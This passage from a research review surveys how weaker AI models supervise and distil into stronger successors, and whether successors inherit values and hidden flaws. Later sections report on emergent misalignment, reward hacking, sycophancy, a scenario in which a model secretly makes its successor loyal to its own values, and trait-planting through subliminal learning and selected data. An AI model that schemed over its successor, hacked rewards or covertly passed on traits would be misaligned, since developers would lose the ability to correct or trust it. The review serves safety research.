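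In tests with students of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, this method beat Direct-OPD's average scores in both mathematics and code by 1.2 to 2.7 points. The two larger students outscored their 4-billion-parameter teacher in both subjects. When the researchers assigned the weights to random positions in the text, the 8-billion-parameter student's mathematics average fell from 56.1% to 51.2%, which was worse than using no weights. The scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used AIME 2024 both to choose the best version of each student and as part of the mathematics average.

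A teacher used in this way does not have to be competent. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) reports that a student improved at mathematics by using a copy of itself that had been deliberately trained until its probabilities became extreme and its performance degraded. The student learns from a contrast between models, so the teacher's own score matters less.

### Keeping the student's own rewards

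Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. In tests by Hou and colleagues, Direct-OPD did better than ordinary on-policy distillation for all three students in both subjects. Park and colleagues found the reverse on a mathematics competition and two kinds of logic puzzle, where Direct-OPD averaged 37.8%, ordinary on-policy distillation 45.7% and W2S-OPD 49.2%. Park and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers, which may not have suited their models, and averaged scores across training, which favours methods that learn quickly. Both groups also compared Direct-OPD with a method of their own.

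On-Policy Reverse Distillation, the method from Park and colleagues, averaged 60.8% on the same three tasks. Unlike in the other methods, the student does its own reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers. At each token, this training produces an update to the student's preferences. The method splits the update into a part along the direction of the weak model's change and a part at right angles to it, then multiplies the first part by 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

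If the checked answers push the student in the opposite direction to the weak model's change, the method strengthens that movement too, though only gradually at the start of training. If they produce no update, the method adds none. The weak model can therefore speed up learning without the student having to imitate it.

On the competition mathematics described earlier, the student averaged 51.9% during training, compared with 39.4% for reinforcement learning alone and 38.7% for the teacher. On coding tasks, a 14-billion-parameter student averaged 40.1%, compared with 35.8% for reinforcement learning alone and 38.2% for its 8-billion-parameter teacher. Even a half-trained teacher that solved only 29% of one kind of logic puzzle helped its student reach about 88%. The students' writing style also stayed closer to a reinforcement-learning-only model's than to the teacher's, whereas ordinary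 on-policy distillation made it more like the teacher's.

The method stops helping when the student gets every attempt at a problem wrong, because all the attempts receive the same reward and there is no update to strengthen. Park and colleagues saw this with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model that gave mostly invalid answers to the logic puzzles.

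## How can a teacher's weaknesses be made up for?

On-Policy Reverse Distillation works because a program checks the student's answers. For tasks without such a program, a developer has to improve the weak signal another way. Researchers have tried predicting which of the teacher's labels to trust, using several teachers, asking the teacher for something easier than a verdict, and letting the student label its own data.

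### Knowing when the teacher is right

A weak teacher would do little harm if a developer could pick out its correct labels and discard the rest. The obvious guide is the teacher's own confidence, but language models are often confident in wrong answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, looked inside the teacher instead. Their trust function is a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal activations at the last token of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The procedure has four steps:

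1. The teacher answers questions whose correct answers are known, and the trust function learns to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. The teacher labels a new set of questions.
3. The trust function scores these labels, and the researchers keep those with the highest scores.
4. The student trains only on the labels they kept.

In the general-knowledge experiment, the trust function learned from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then scored labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. A teacher with 0.6 billion parameters answered 52.6% of the test questions correctly, but 98% of its labels that passed the filter were correct. The table gives percentage scores for the largest student in each experiment with the smallest teachers. Every training method used the same number of examples.

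| Task and models | Teacher | Student before | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
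| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the best of these results as "near-lossless". Their measure of recovery starts from the student's score before training, whereas PGR starts from the teacher's score. By their stricter measure, random weak labels in the first row recover 12% of the possible improvement and trusted ones recover 96%. The corresponding PGRs are 83% and 99%, which show the benefit of filtering much less clearly because the student was already far ahead of its teacher before training.

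The benefit of filtering varies. In mathematics, only 69% of the trusted labels were correct, and filtering added just 0.6 points to what random weak labels achieved. In chess, the OLMo2 student scored 13 points lower than with correct labels, while the Qwen3 student scored higher. Most of the Qwen3 student's advantage came from the filter changing which puzzles it saw. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the score barely changed, from 44.1% to 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but random puzzles of matching difficulty did not help the largest student.

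A developer also has to decide how many labels to trust. If people check n of the labels above some trust score and find that a share r are wrong, the true share of wrong labels is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

r + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

If 50 of 1,000 checked labels are wrong and δ is 5%, the limit is about 8.9%. In a test with a limit of 10%, the researchers could keep only 16% of the teacher's labels. The guarantee applies to a single trust score chosen in advance, and it weakens if the developer tries many scores and picks the best.

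The method needs correct answers from a related task in the same format. Trust functions became less reliable when the researchers moved them to a different format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Correct answers are plentiful in mathematics, but for honesty or tact a developer would need enough replies that people had already judged carefully to train the trust function to recognise the earlier model's misjudgements.

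### Knowing when the student needs no teacher

Much of a weak teacher's labelling is unnecessary, because the student can already answer those questions correctly. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues gives weight to the student's own answer on every question. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give it weight only where it is likely to be right.

Researchers use a different labelled dataset to train the student to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. The student answers each question, the researchers compare its answer with the correct one, and the student learns to predict the result. A 14-billion-parameter model gave itself a 99.6% chance of correctly judging whether "cancer" was the right answer to a question about uncontrolled cell division. It gave itself a 13.4% chance of correctly judging whether "acid snow" was the right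 answer to a question about nitrogen and sulphur oxides dissolving in rain.

When the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions:

new label = 0.9 × teacher's label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels for similar questions

If the teacher gives a 40% chance of yes and similar questions average 90%, the new label is 45%.

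With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, this raised PGR from 45% to 71% on science questions, from 18% to 41% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 21% to 45% on commonsense reading questions. When the teacher was the much weaker GPT-2, trusting the student everywhere was harmful on the reading questions. The confidence loss produced a PGR of −11%, compared with 4% for naive fine-tuning and 15% for the selective method.

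Self-assessment contributed more than the adjustment of labels. On the yes-or-no reading questions, removing self-assessment lowered PGR from 41% to 31%, while removing the adjustment lowered it only to 38%. Part of the gain may come from the second dataset, which gives the student information about correct answers that naive fine-tuning does not. The need for known answers also limits the method, because nobody has an answer key for delicate requests comparable to the one for science questions.

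### Combining and choosing teachers

Developers usually have more than one earlier model available, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-6 Astra. Using several teachers helps most when the task is unfamiliar to all of them, since some will perform better than others.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much unfamiliar data harms training with a single teacher. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels ended up less accurate than its teacher. A new AI model could face the same problem if its predecessor labels tasks that barely existed when the predecessor was trained, such as work with a new kind of software tool.

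RAVEN trains the student on a weighted average of several teachers' predictions and adjusts the weights during training. If the weights were adjusted from the start, all the weight could go to whichever teacher happens to agree with the untrained student. To prevent this, the student first trains on examples on which all the teachers agree, with the weights kept equal. Training then alternates between improving the student and adjusting the weights.

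In one experiment, three 0.5-billion-parameter models taught a 7-billion-parameter model to be harmless. The teachers had learned which replies people found more helpful. GPT-4o judged the results. PGR was 22% with one teacher, 41% with three equally weighted teachers and 59% with RAVEN. On three image datasets with unfamiliar data, the corresponding average PGRs were much lower, at 2%, 10% and 16%. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no correct labels.

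It would be natural to conclude that a developer should simply find the most accurate teacher. But the gap that Li and Cai found between a teacher's accuracy and its usefulness also matters when teachers are combined. Suppose one teacher has an error of 2, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of 10, of which the student can represent only 0.5. Their errors are unrelated. Combining them for the greatest accuracy gives the first teacher a weight of 5/6 and the second 1/6, so the student inherits

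(5/6)² × 2 + (1/6)² × 0.5 ≈ 1.40

The best weights for the student are 0.2 and 0.8, with which it inherits

0.2² × 2 + 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.40

A teacher that seems poor can deserve most of the weight. Li and Cai show that weighting teachers by their own accuracy can give results arbitrarily worse than the best achievable. They also describe two cases that can be told apart only with correct labels. The best weights for the two teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

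The two studies are compatible. In most of the RAVEN experiments, the teachers had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting points. The student could probably represent a similar share of each teacher's errors, which makes accuracy a good guide. Accuracy is a less reliable guide when the teachers are earlier models that differ in size, data or post-training.

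### Changing the teacher's job

Pointing out a possible flaw is often easier than giving the right answer. A weak model may detect that a proof skips a case even if it can't complete the proof. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the weak model as a critic. The strong model answers, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises its answer.

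Without any training, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%, using a critic with 3.8 billion parameters. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that solved only 40% of them itself helped raise an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

Some of this improvement probably came from having a second try. The strong model's baseline was a single answer, and the researchers did not test it revising without criticism. They did test it with misleading critiques, using ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one wherever they could find them, and it still scored 68.3% on IFEval. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, misleading critiques lowered the model's score. Given four attempts at each question, it answered correctly at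 least once on 74.8% of questions without criticism, 77.3% with the original critiques and 68.2% with misleading ones.

The researchers then trained the student to do as well without the critic. In on-policy critique distillation, the student's teacher is a copy of itself that can see the critique:

1. The student answers a question, the critic comments, and the student revises its answer.
2. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant.
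3. The copy that can see the critique teaches the student by on-policy distillation, using the student's original answer.

IFEval scores rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, the average score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The filter in the second step requires the correct answers, although the method is meant for tasks where the supervisor cannot provide them. A developer who has them could also reward correct answers directly. Without them, the filter could select criticism only by its relevance, which doesn't rule out misleading criticism.

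Debate also makes the teacher's job easier, because the teacher only has to weigh the relevant considerations, not find them. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two additional models debate each proposed answer to a science question, one arguing that it is correct and the other that it is wrong. After several rounds, the weak teacher reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and the student trains on these labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies the idea to the rewards that a stronger model trains on. The teacher must still recognise the better argument, so debate would not correct a blind spot that the teacher shares with both debaters.

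### Doing without a teacher

If training on weak labels mostly brings out what the student already knows, the student might manage without the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained models on labels that the models had generated themselves. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

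score = α · Σ log P(each label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all reflect one concept. The second term counts logical conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without the second term, the search can settle on giving every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The weight α balances the two terms.

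For example, four claims might need labels: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. To be consistent, the labels must mark one claim in each opposing pair as true. For a model trained on a great deal of human writing, "honesty" and "correct code" are a more natural combination than "honesty" and "cheating", so labels that favour honesty and correct code get a high score.

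ICM starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

Wen and colleagues compared these labels with several alternatives, including labels from GPT-4o, a finished assistant. The students were Llama models with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the truthfulness and helpfulness tests.

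| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | The student's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender from a post | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The students' own labels were better than GPT-4o's on all four tasks. On the last task, which the researchers chose because models are much better at it than people, human annotators were right about 60% of the time. Random errors at the same overall rate did more harm than the errors in the students' own labels, so the students were not simply tolerant of mistakes.

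The researchers also used a version of ICM to train a reward model without human labels for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But one of Anthropic's own reward models produced the scores, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standard.

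ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. The theoretical reason given in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. A company's particular rules for its assistant may be just as hard for ICM to find.

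A more troubling failure occurs when the wrong concept stands out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods, including one that needs less compute than ICM and produces labels about as accurate. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct label, as on mathematics. A developer with no correct labels might not notice either failure.

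Self-training can also strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 108 open models to misbehave, then applied seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*). In one method, the model writes three replies and trains on the one it finds most probable. In another, it learns to produce the same internal activations whether or not the user hints at a preferred answer. ICM was not among the seven.

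Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment (wider misconduct caused by narrow training on bad advice) in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, and reliance on misleading shortcuts in 50%, the rate expected by chance. It reduced sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, in only 25%. Matching internal activations cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19.

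Africa and Mani suggest that the results differ because one behaviour is more stable than the other. The reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, so their replies rarely agreed. The sycophantic models used almost the same formula of praise and confirmation every time, so a method that favours agreement will favour that formula. Choosing among replies or redrafting them also seems to matter, since sycophancy hardly changed when models trained on a single, unselected reply of their own.

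These models were already sycophantic, whereas in earlier research on ordinary models the same kind of training reinforced good behaviour. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but barely changed it in versions that had been through RLHF. A developer who wants a successor to learn from labels it produces itself would therefore do better to train it to behave well first, and an earlier model could help with that.

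### Choosing between the earlier model and other supervisors

Human experts are hard to replace as a source of standards, because a capable model can apply a standard well and still be poor at inventing one. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI judges that assess the quality of sources in AI-written answers. One judge, which used Claude Code with guidance from experts, scored 0.79 for agreement with experts on which sources were bad, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When AI agents wrote their own criteria from a brief description, Codex scored 0.30 and Claude 0.03.

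Experts are less suited to applying their standards to hundreds of thousands of replies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgement as fast becoming the weakest part of oversight, because people working under time pressure make errors that the model then learns in training.

AI assistance can reduce these errors, though the evidence is modest. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos and then revised their ratings after seeing an AI judge's scores and explanations. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Measured against reference ratings made without AI, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points, and the study had no comparison group that revised its ratings without AI help. The experts also agreed more with one another afterwards, which could be due to better judgement or to relying on the same advice.

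The student is a strong candidate to supply its own labels when pretraining has made a concept familiar and the developer can check that the student has found the right one. Labels produced under these conditions beat GPT-4o's in tests by Wen and colleagues. The earlier model has the advantage when it learned something in post-training that its successor's base model lacks, such as how to use a company's tools or when to refuse a request. It is also the practical choice when the successor needs far more judgements than people can supply, but people can check a sample of them.

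The imaginary code reviewer from earlier overlooks a subtle memory error but always reports a failed test. Its successor would need different supervision for each habit. For the memory error, the developer should rely on running the code and on what the successor already knows. For candour, the earlier model can label most replies, while experts set the standard and decide the difficult cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends dividing the work between AI judges and clinicians in a similar way. It also recommends random audits that include the cases labelled by AI, because systematic errors in those labels may be hard to find. None of the clinical studies it reviews has used clinical measures independent of the AI judge to directly compare training on AI labels with training on clinicians' labels.

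## Does the successor inherit the earlier model's values and hidden flaws?

A developer that has an earlier model label responses for candour is counting on the successor to become candid. The broader hope is that an earlier model can pass on its behaviour as a whole. Suppose a company has a model that has behaved well through long testing and heavy use. The company trains a new base model on that model's replies or judgements, so that the new model learns to behave well while its skills are still modest, and then uses reinforcement learning to make it more capable. If this works, the company never has to correct a model that is already both highly capable and badly behaved.

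The plan fails if the new model does not learn the earlier model's good conduct, or if its own bad tendencies remain underneath that conduct. It also fails if the new model inherits the earlier model's undetected flaws, or if reinforcement learning erodes the good conduct.

### Conduct that tests can reveal

Early experiments on this question used tiny models. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (first released in 2024), Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) had the small version of GPT-2 teach the medium one to recognise unsafe requests. The teacher was right 72.5% of the time, the student 75.0% and the ceiling model 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.18. In a second task, the models continued sentences and a separate program scored the results for toxicity. The teacher averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling model 0.200. Ye and colleagues report a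 PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained, and the usual formula gives 0.63. The student also beat its teacher at judging whether a passage from a privacy policy was relevant to a question.

These results show the usual weak-to-strong effect on safety-related subjects. They provide little evidence about how the models behave, because recognising an unsafe request is a different skill from declining it. In one published example, the teacher and student both failed to recognise that a request was unsafe and answered it.

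Later work found that copying a safe model's replies can make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller open models on them. They measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to a separate set of 3,150 prompts. The teacher's own rate was 3.1%. After fine-tuning, the rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3-8B it rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not statistically significant.

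Zhang and colleagues suggest three possible causes. About a third of the teacher's replies were "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing, and these may have blurred a distinction the students had already learned. Removing them from the training data reduced or reversed the harm, depending on the student. The students may also have magnified the teacher's few lapses, or forgotten some of their earlier safety training while learning a narrow new task. Forgetting should matter less for a successor that starts as a base model, because it has little safety training to lose. The other two could affect any student.

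A student can also keep unsafe behaviour from before its training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained students on the reasoning that other models wrote as they worked through safety policies before replying. The students learned to reason in the same way but still gave some unsafe answers. Each student was more similar to the version from before this training on unsafe replies than on safe ones, in both next-token probabilities and internal activations. This suggests that the unsafe replies are left over from the older model.

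This suggested a remedy in which the student writes eight replies and the developer keeps the one whose activations least resemble the older model's. On three sets of attacks, this reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 28% to 35%, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. A company therefore can't assume that a well-behaved teacher will replace the bad tendencies its new base model has absorbed from the web.

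Weak teachers also harmed the stronger models they taught. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters supplied the reasoning for one with 14 billion, the larger model lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests. This is consistent with the damage seen elsewhere when models imitate a weaker model's text.

Some of a successor's errors may not be inherited from the earlier model. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained strong models on weak models' judgements about helpful and harmless replies, then looked for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak one undecided. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a case counts if the strong model gives the better reply less than a 30% chance of being better while the weak model's figure lies between 30% and 70%. They call this "blind-spot deception", though the measure does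 not require any intent to deceive. Such mistakes were most common where the strong model's confidence varied most. A developer who audited only the earlier model's confident errors would miss these mistakes.

### Whether good conduct lasts

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of lasting safety. The teacher was SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safe text, refusals or educational articles. SafeLM stays safe through later training better than most models do, but it is poor at general tasks.

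Shang and colleagues combined on-policy distillation from SafeLM with ordinary safety and instruction data, which helped preserve the student's abilities. They then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after.

| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
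| 1.7B student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| 1.7B student, trained on SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| 1.7B student, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 1.7B student, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safe teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Llama 8B, ordinary safety training only | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama 8B, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.4% | 11.9% |

Every model looked safe before the mathematics training, so testing them at that point would have given the developer almost no information about which ones would stay safe. A student nearly five times SafeLM's size acquired some of its ability to stay safe through further training, and the students kept their general abilities, which were much better than SafeLM's. This is encouraging for the idea that weaker models can teach stronger ones how to behave.

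The ordinary safe teacher, however, did not pass on durable safety. Its safety came from post-training, as most assistants' does. An earlier model that behaves well only on the surface may therefore produce a successor that does the same. When Shang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the mathematics examples with harmful ones, SafeLM's distilled 1.7B student was still slightly safer than the ordinary one, but not when they replaced a fifth. Fine-tuning on mathematics is also a much milder test than the reinforcement learning that a frontier model goes through.

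### Traits in unrelated data

A developer can test for refusals, but may not know to test for a trait that nobody has noticed in the earlier model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that such a trait can pass to a student through data with no visible connection to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

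1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats as its favourite animal. Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning.

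Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect between models that had started from different random parameters, and their theory explains why a shared start matters. A simplified version goes as follows. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) records how the output responds to each parameter. A student that begins as the original model, and takes one small step towards matching the teacher's output, moves its parameters in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

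δ · J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ = |J(x)δ|² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative for any input, so matching the teacher on numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, including on the subject of cats. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its J(x) is different.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love cats works much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. This vector affects both the numbers the teacher writes and what it says about animals. As the student learns to reproduce the numbers, it acquires a similar vector and the preference that goes with it. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

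Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, so one model's numbers should carry little information for another. Blank and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model's vector for a trait helped it predict numbers from a teacher with that trait. The vectors reliably helped with numbers from the same model, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen.

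The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions at the top of the conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when they matched the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% when they were absent. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9%.

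Misalignment can pass from teacher to student through on-policy distillation, even though the student never trains on the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher misaligned by training it on bad answers in one narrow area. The student began as the same aligned model the teacher had come from, and all its training prompts were harmless. It became more misaligned than when it trained on the teacher's replies, although a developer who filtered the text would have found nothing to remove.

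Good conduct can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Askin and colleagues also found that an aligned teacher restored a misaligned model's alignment, and that aligned examples from almost any single subject and type of task were enough. As in their other experiments, the teacher and student shared a starting model.

### A successor with a new base model

A newly pretrained successor has different starting parameters from the earlier model, which should block much of this hidden transfer. But companies sometimes build the successor by further training the earlier model's base. The two models then share a starting point, and the original warning applies in full.

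Most experiments do not cover successors built on a new base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), for instance, follows 30 traits and finds that related ones tend to pass together, but every teacher and student in it starts from the same checkpoint. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, however, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small base models a preference for an animal, had them write numbers, and trained other base models on those numbers. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference.

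| How teacher and student differ | Runs in which the student exceeded the highest control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No difference (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of pretraining data (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting parameters and order of data (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

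The gain is the increase in the probability that the student assigns to the animal's name. A new starting point made the effect much weaker and less frequent but did not remove it. Transfer was well above chance in every row. The largest gain between Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order was 61 points. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would notice.

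Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number appeared. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Some models therefore seem to learn the preference largely from number frequencies, and others from patterns across whole sequences.

With on-policy distillation, the difference between old and new base models mattered less. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including some between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from one developer. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. A weaker earlier model would teach its successor in the same direction, from small to large.

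Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's scores, though not in the training text. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher scored every possible next token and gave "bear" a higher probability than usual. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the scores in one version of the method, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. A developer could use the same precaution, but only against a trait that it already suspects and can tie to particular words.

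Testing the earlier model's behaviour isn't enough to tell how much of a preference it will pass on. Teachers whose training documents stated a preference for bears at the start showed it about as strongly as those whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on substantially less of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that a developer needs to examine a teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

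The choice of examples can also carry a trait, and this route does not depend on a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse replies. It scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction s, such as an order to be cruel, shifts a model towards the better reply:

w = [log p(better | s) − log p(worse | s)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)]

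The researchers kept the pairs with the highest scores, after adjusting for length, and trained a student on them without the instruction. The student moved towards the instructed trait, even when a different model had done the scoring. The researchers selected the data deliberately to plant a trait, but earlier models routinely filter and rank training data, and an unnoticed leaning could bias their selection in a similar way.

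All this evidence concerns simple traits in models far smaller than a commercial assistant. It shows that using a new base model does not reliably stop traits from being passed on, but it gives little idea of how much of a subtler disposition, such as a readiness to hide mistakes, would pass between frontier models.

### Good conduct in pretraining data

An earlier model can also influence its successor's conduct by writing some of the successor's pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's conduct depends on the text about AI in its training data. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI systems. Existing models, including GPT-5 Mini and several open ones, wrote millions of news articles, stories, lectures and research papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes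 choice. In one set the AI acts well and explains why, and in the other it acts badly. Each set made up about 1% of the training text for one model.

The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

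| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices on situations covered by the new documents | Misaligned choices on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus accounts of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus accounts of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect persisted after post-training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, and scores on general tests fell by at most four percentage points.

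This is an attractive use for a weaker teacher, because writing a believable story about an honest AI takes less skill than solving the problems its successor will face. But in the test, a model picks between two described actions, which is easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning on hard problems.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained it further on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens. One version was trained on documents about good AI, another on documents about bad AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

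On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On tests of ordinary chat, the version trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests of agents, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible programming task, the three averages did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had more influence than any of the documents.

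OpenAI used about a sixteenth as many tokens of these documents as Tice and colleagues had, and introduced them later, so the effect might last longer with more documents or an earlier start. The researchers also suggest that reading about bad AI may help a model recognise failures and learn to avoid them. Even so, this experiment comes closest to the sequence originally hoped for, in which a model learns how to behave before reinforcement learning, and the behaviour mostly did not carry over to realistic tasks.

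### Inheritance that nobody chose

Forethought argues that reusing an earlier model's reasoning traces passes on behaviour without anyone deciding that it should, an effect it calls "direct inertia".

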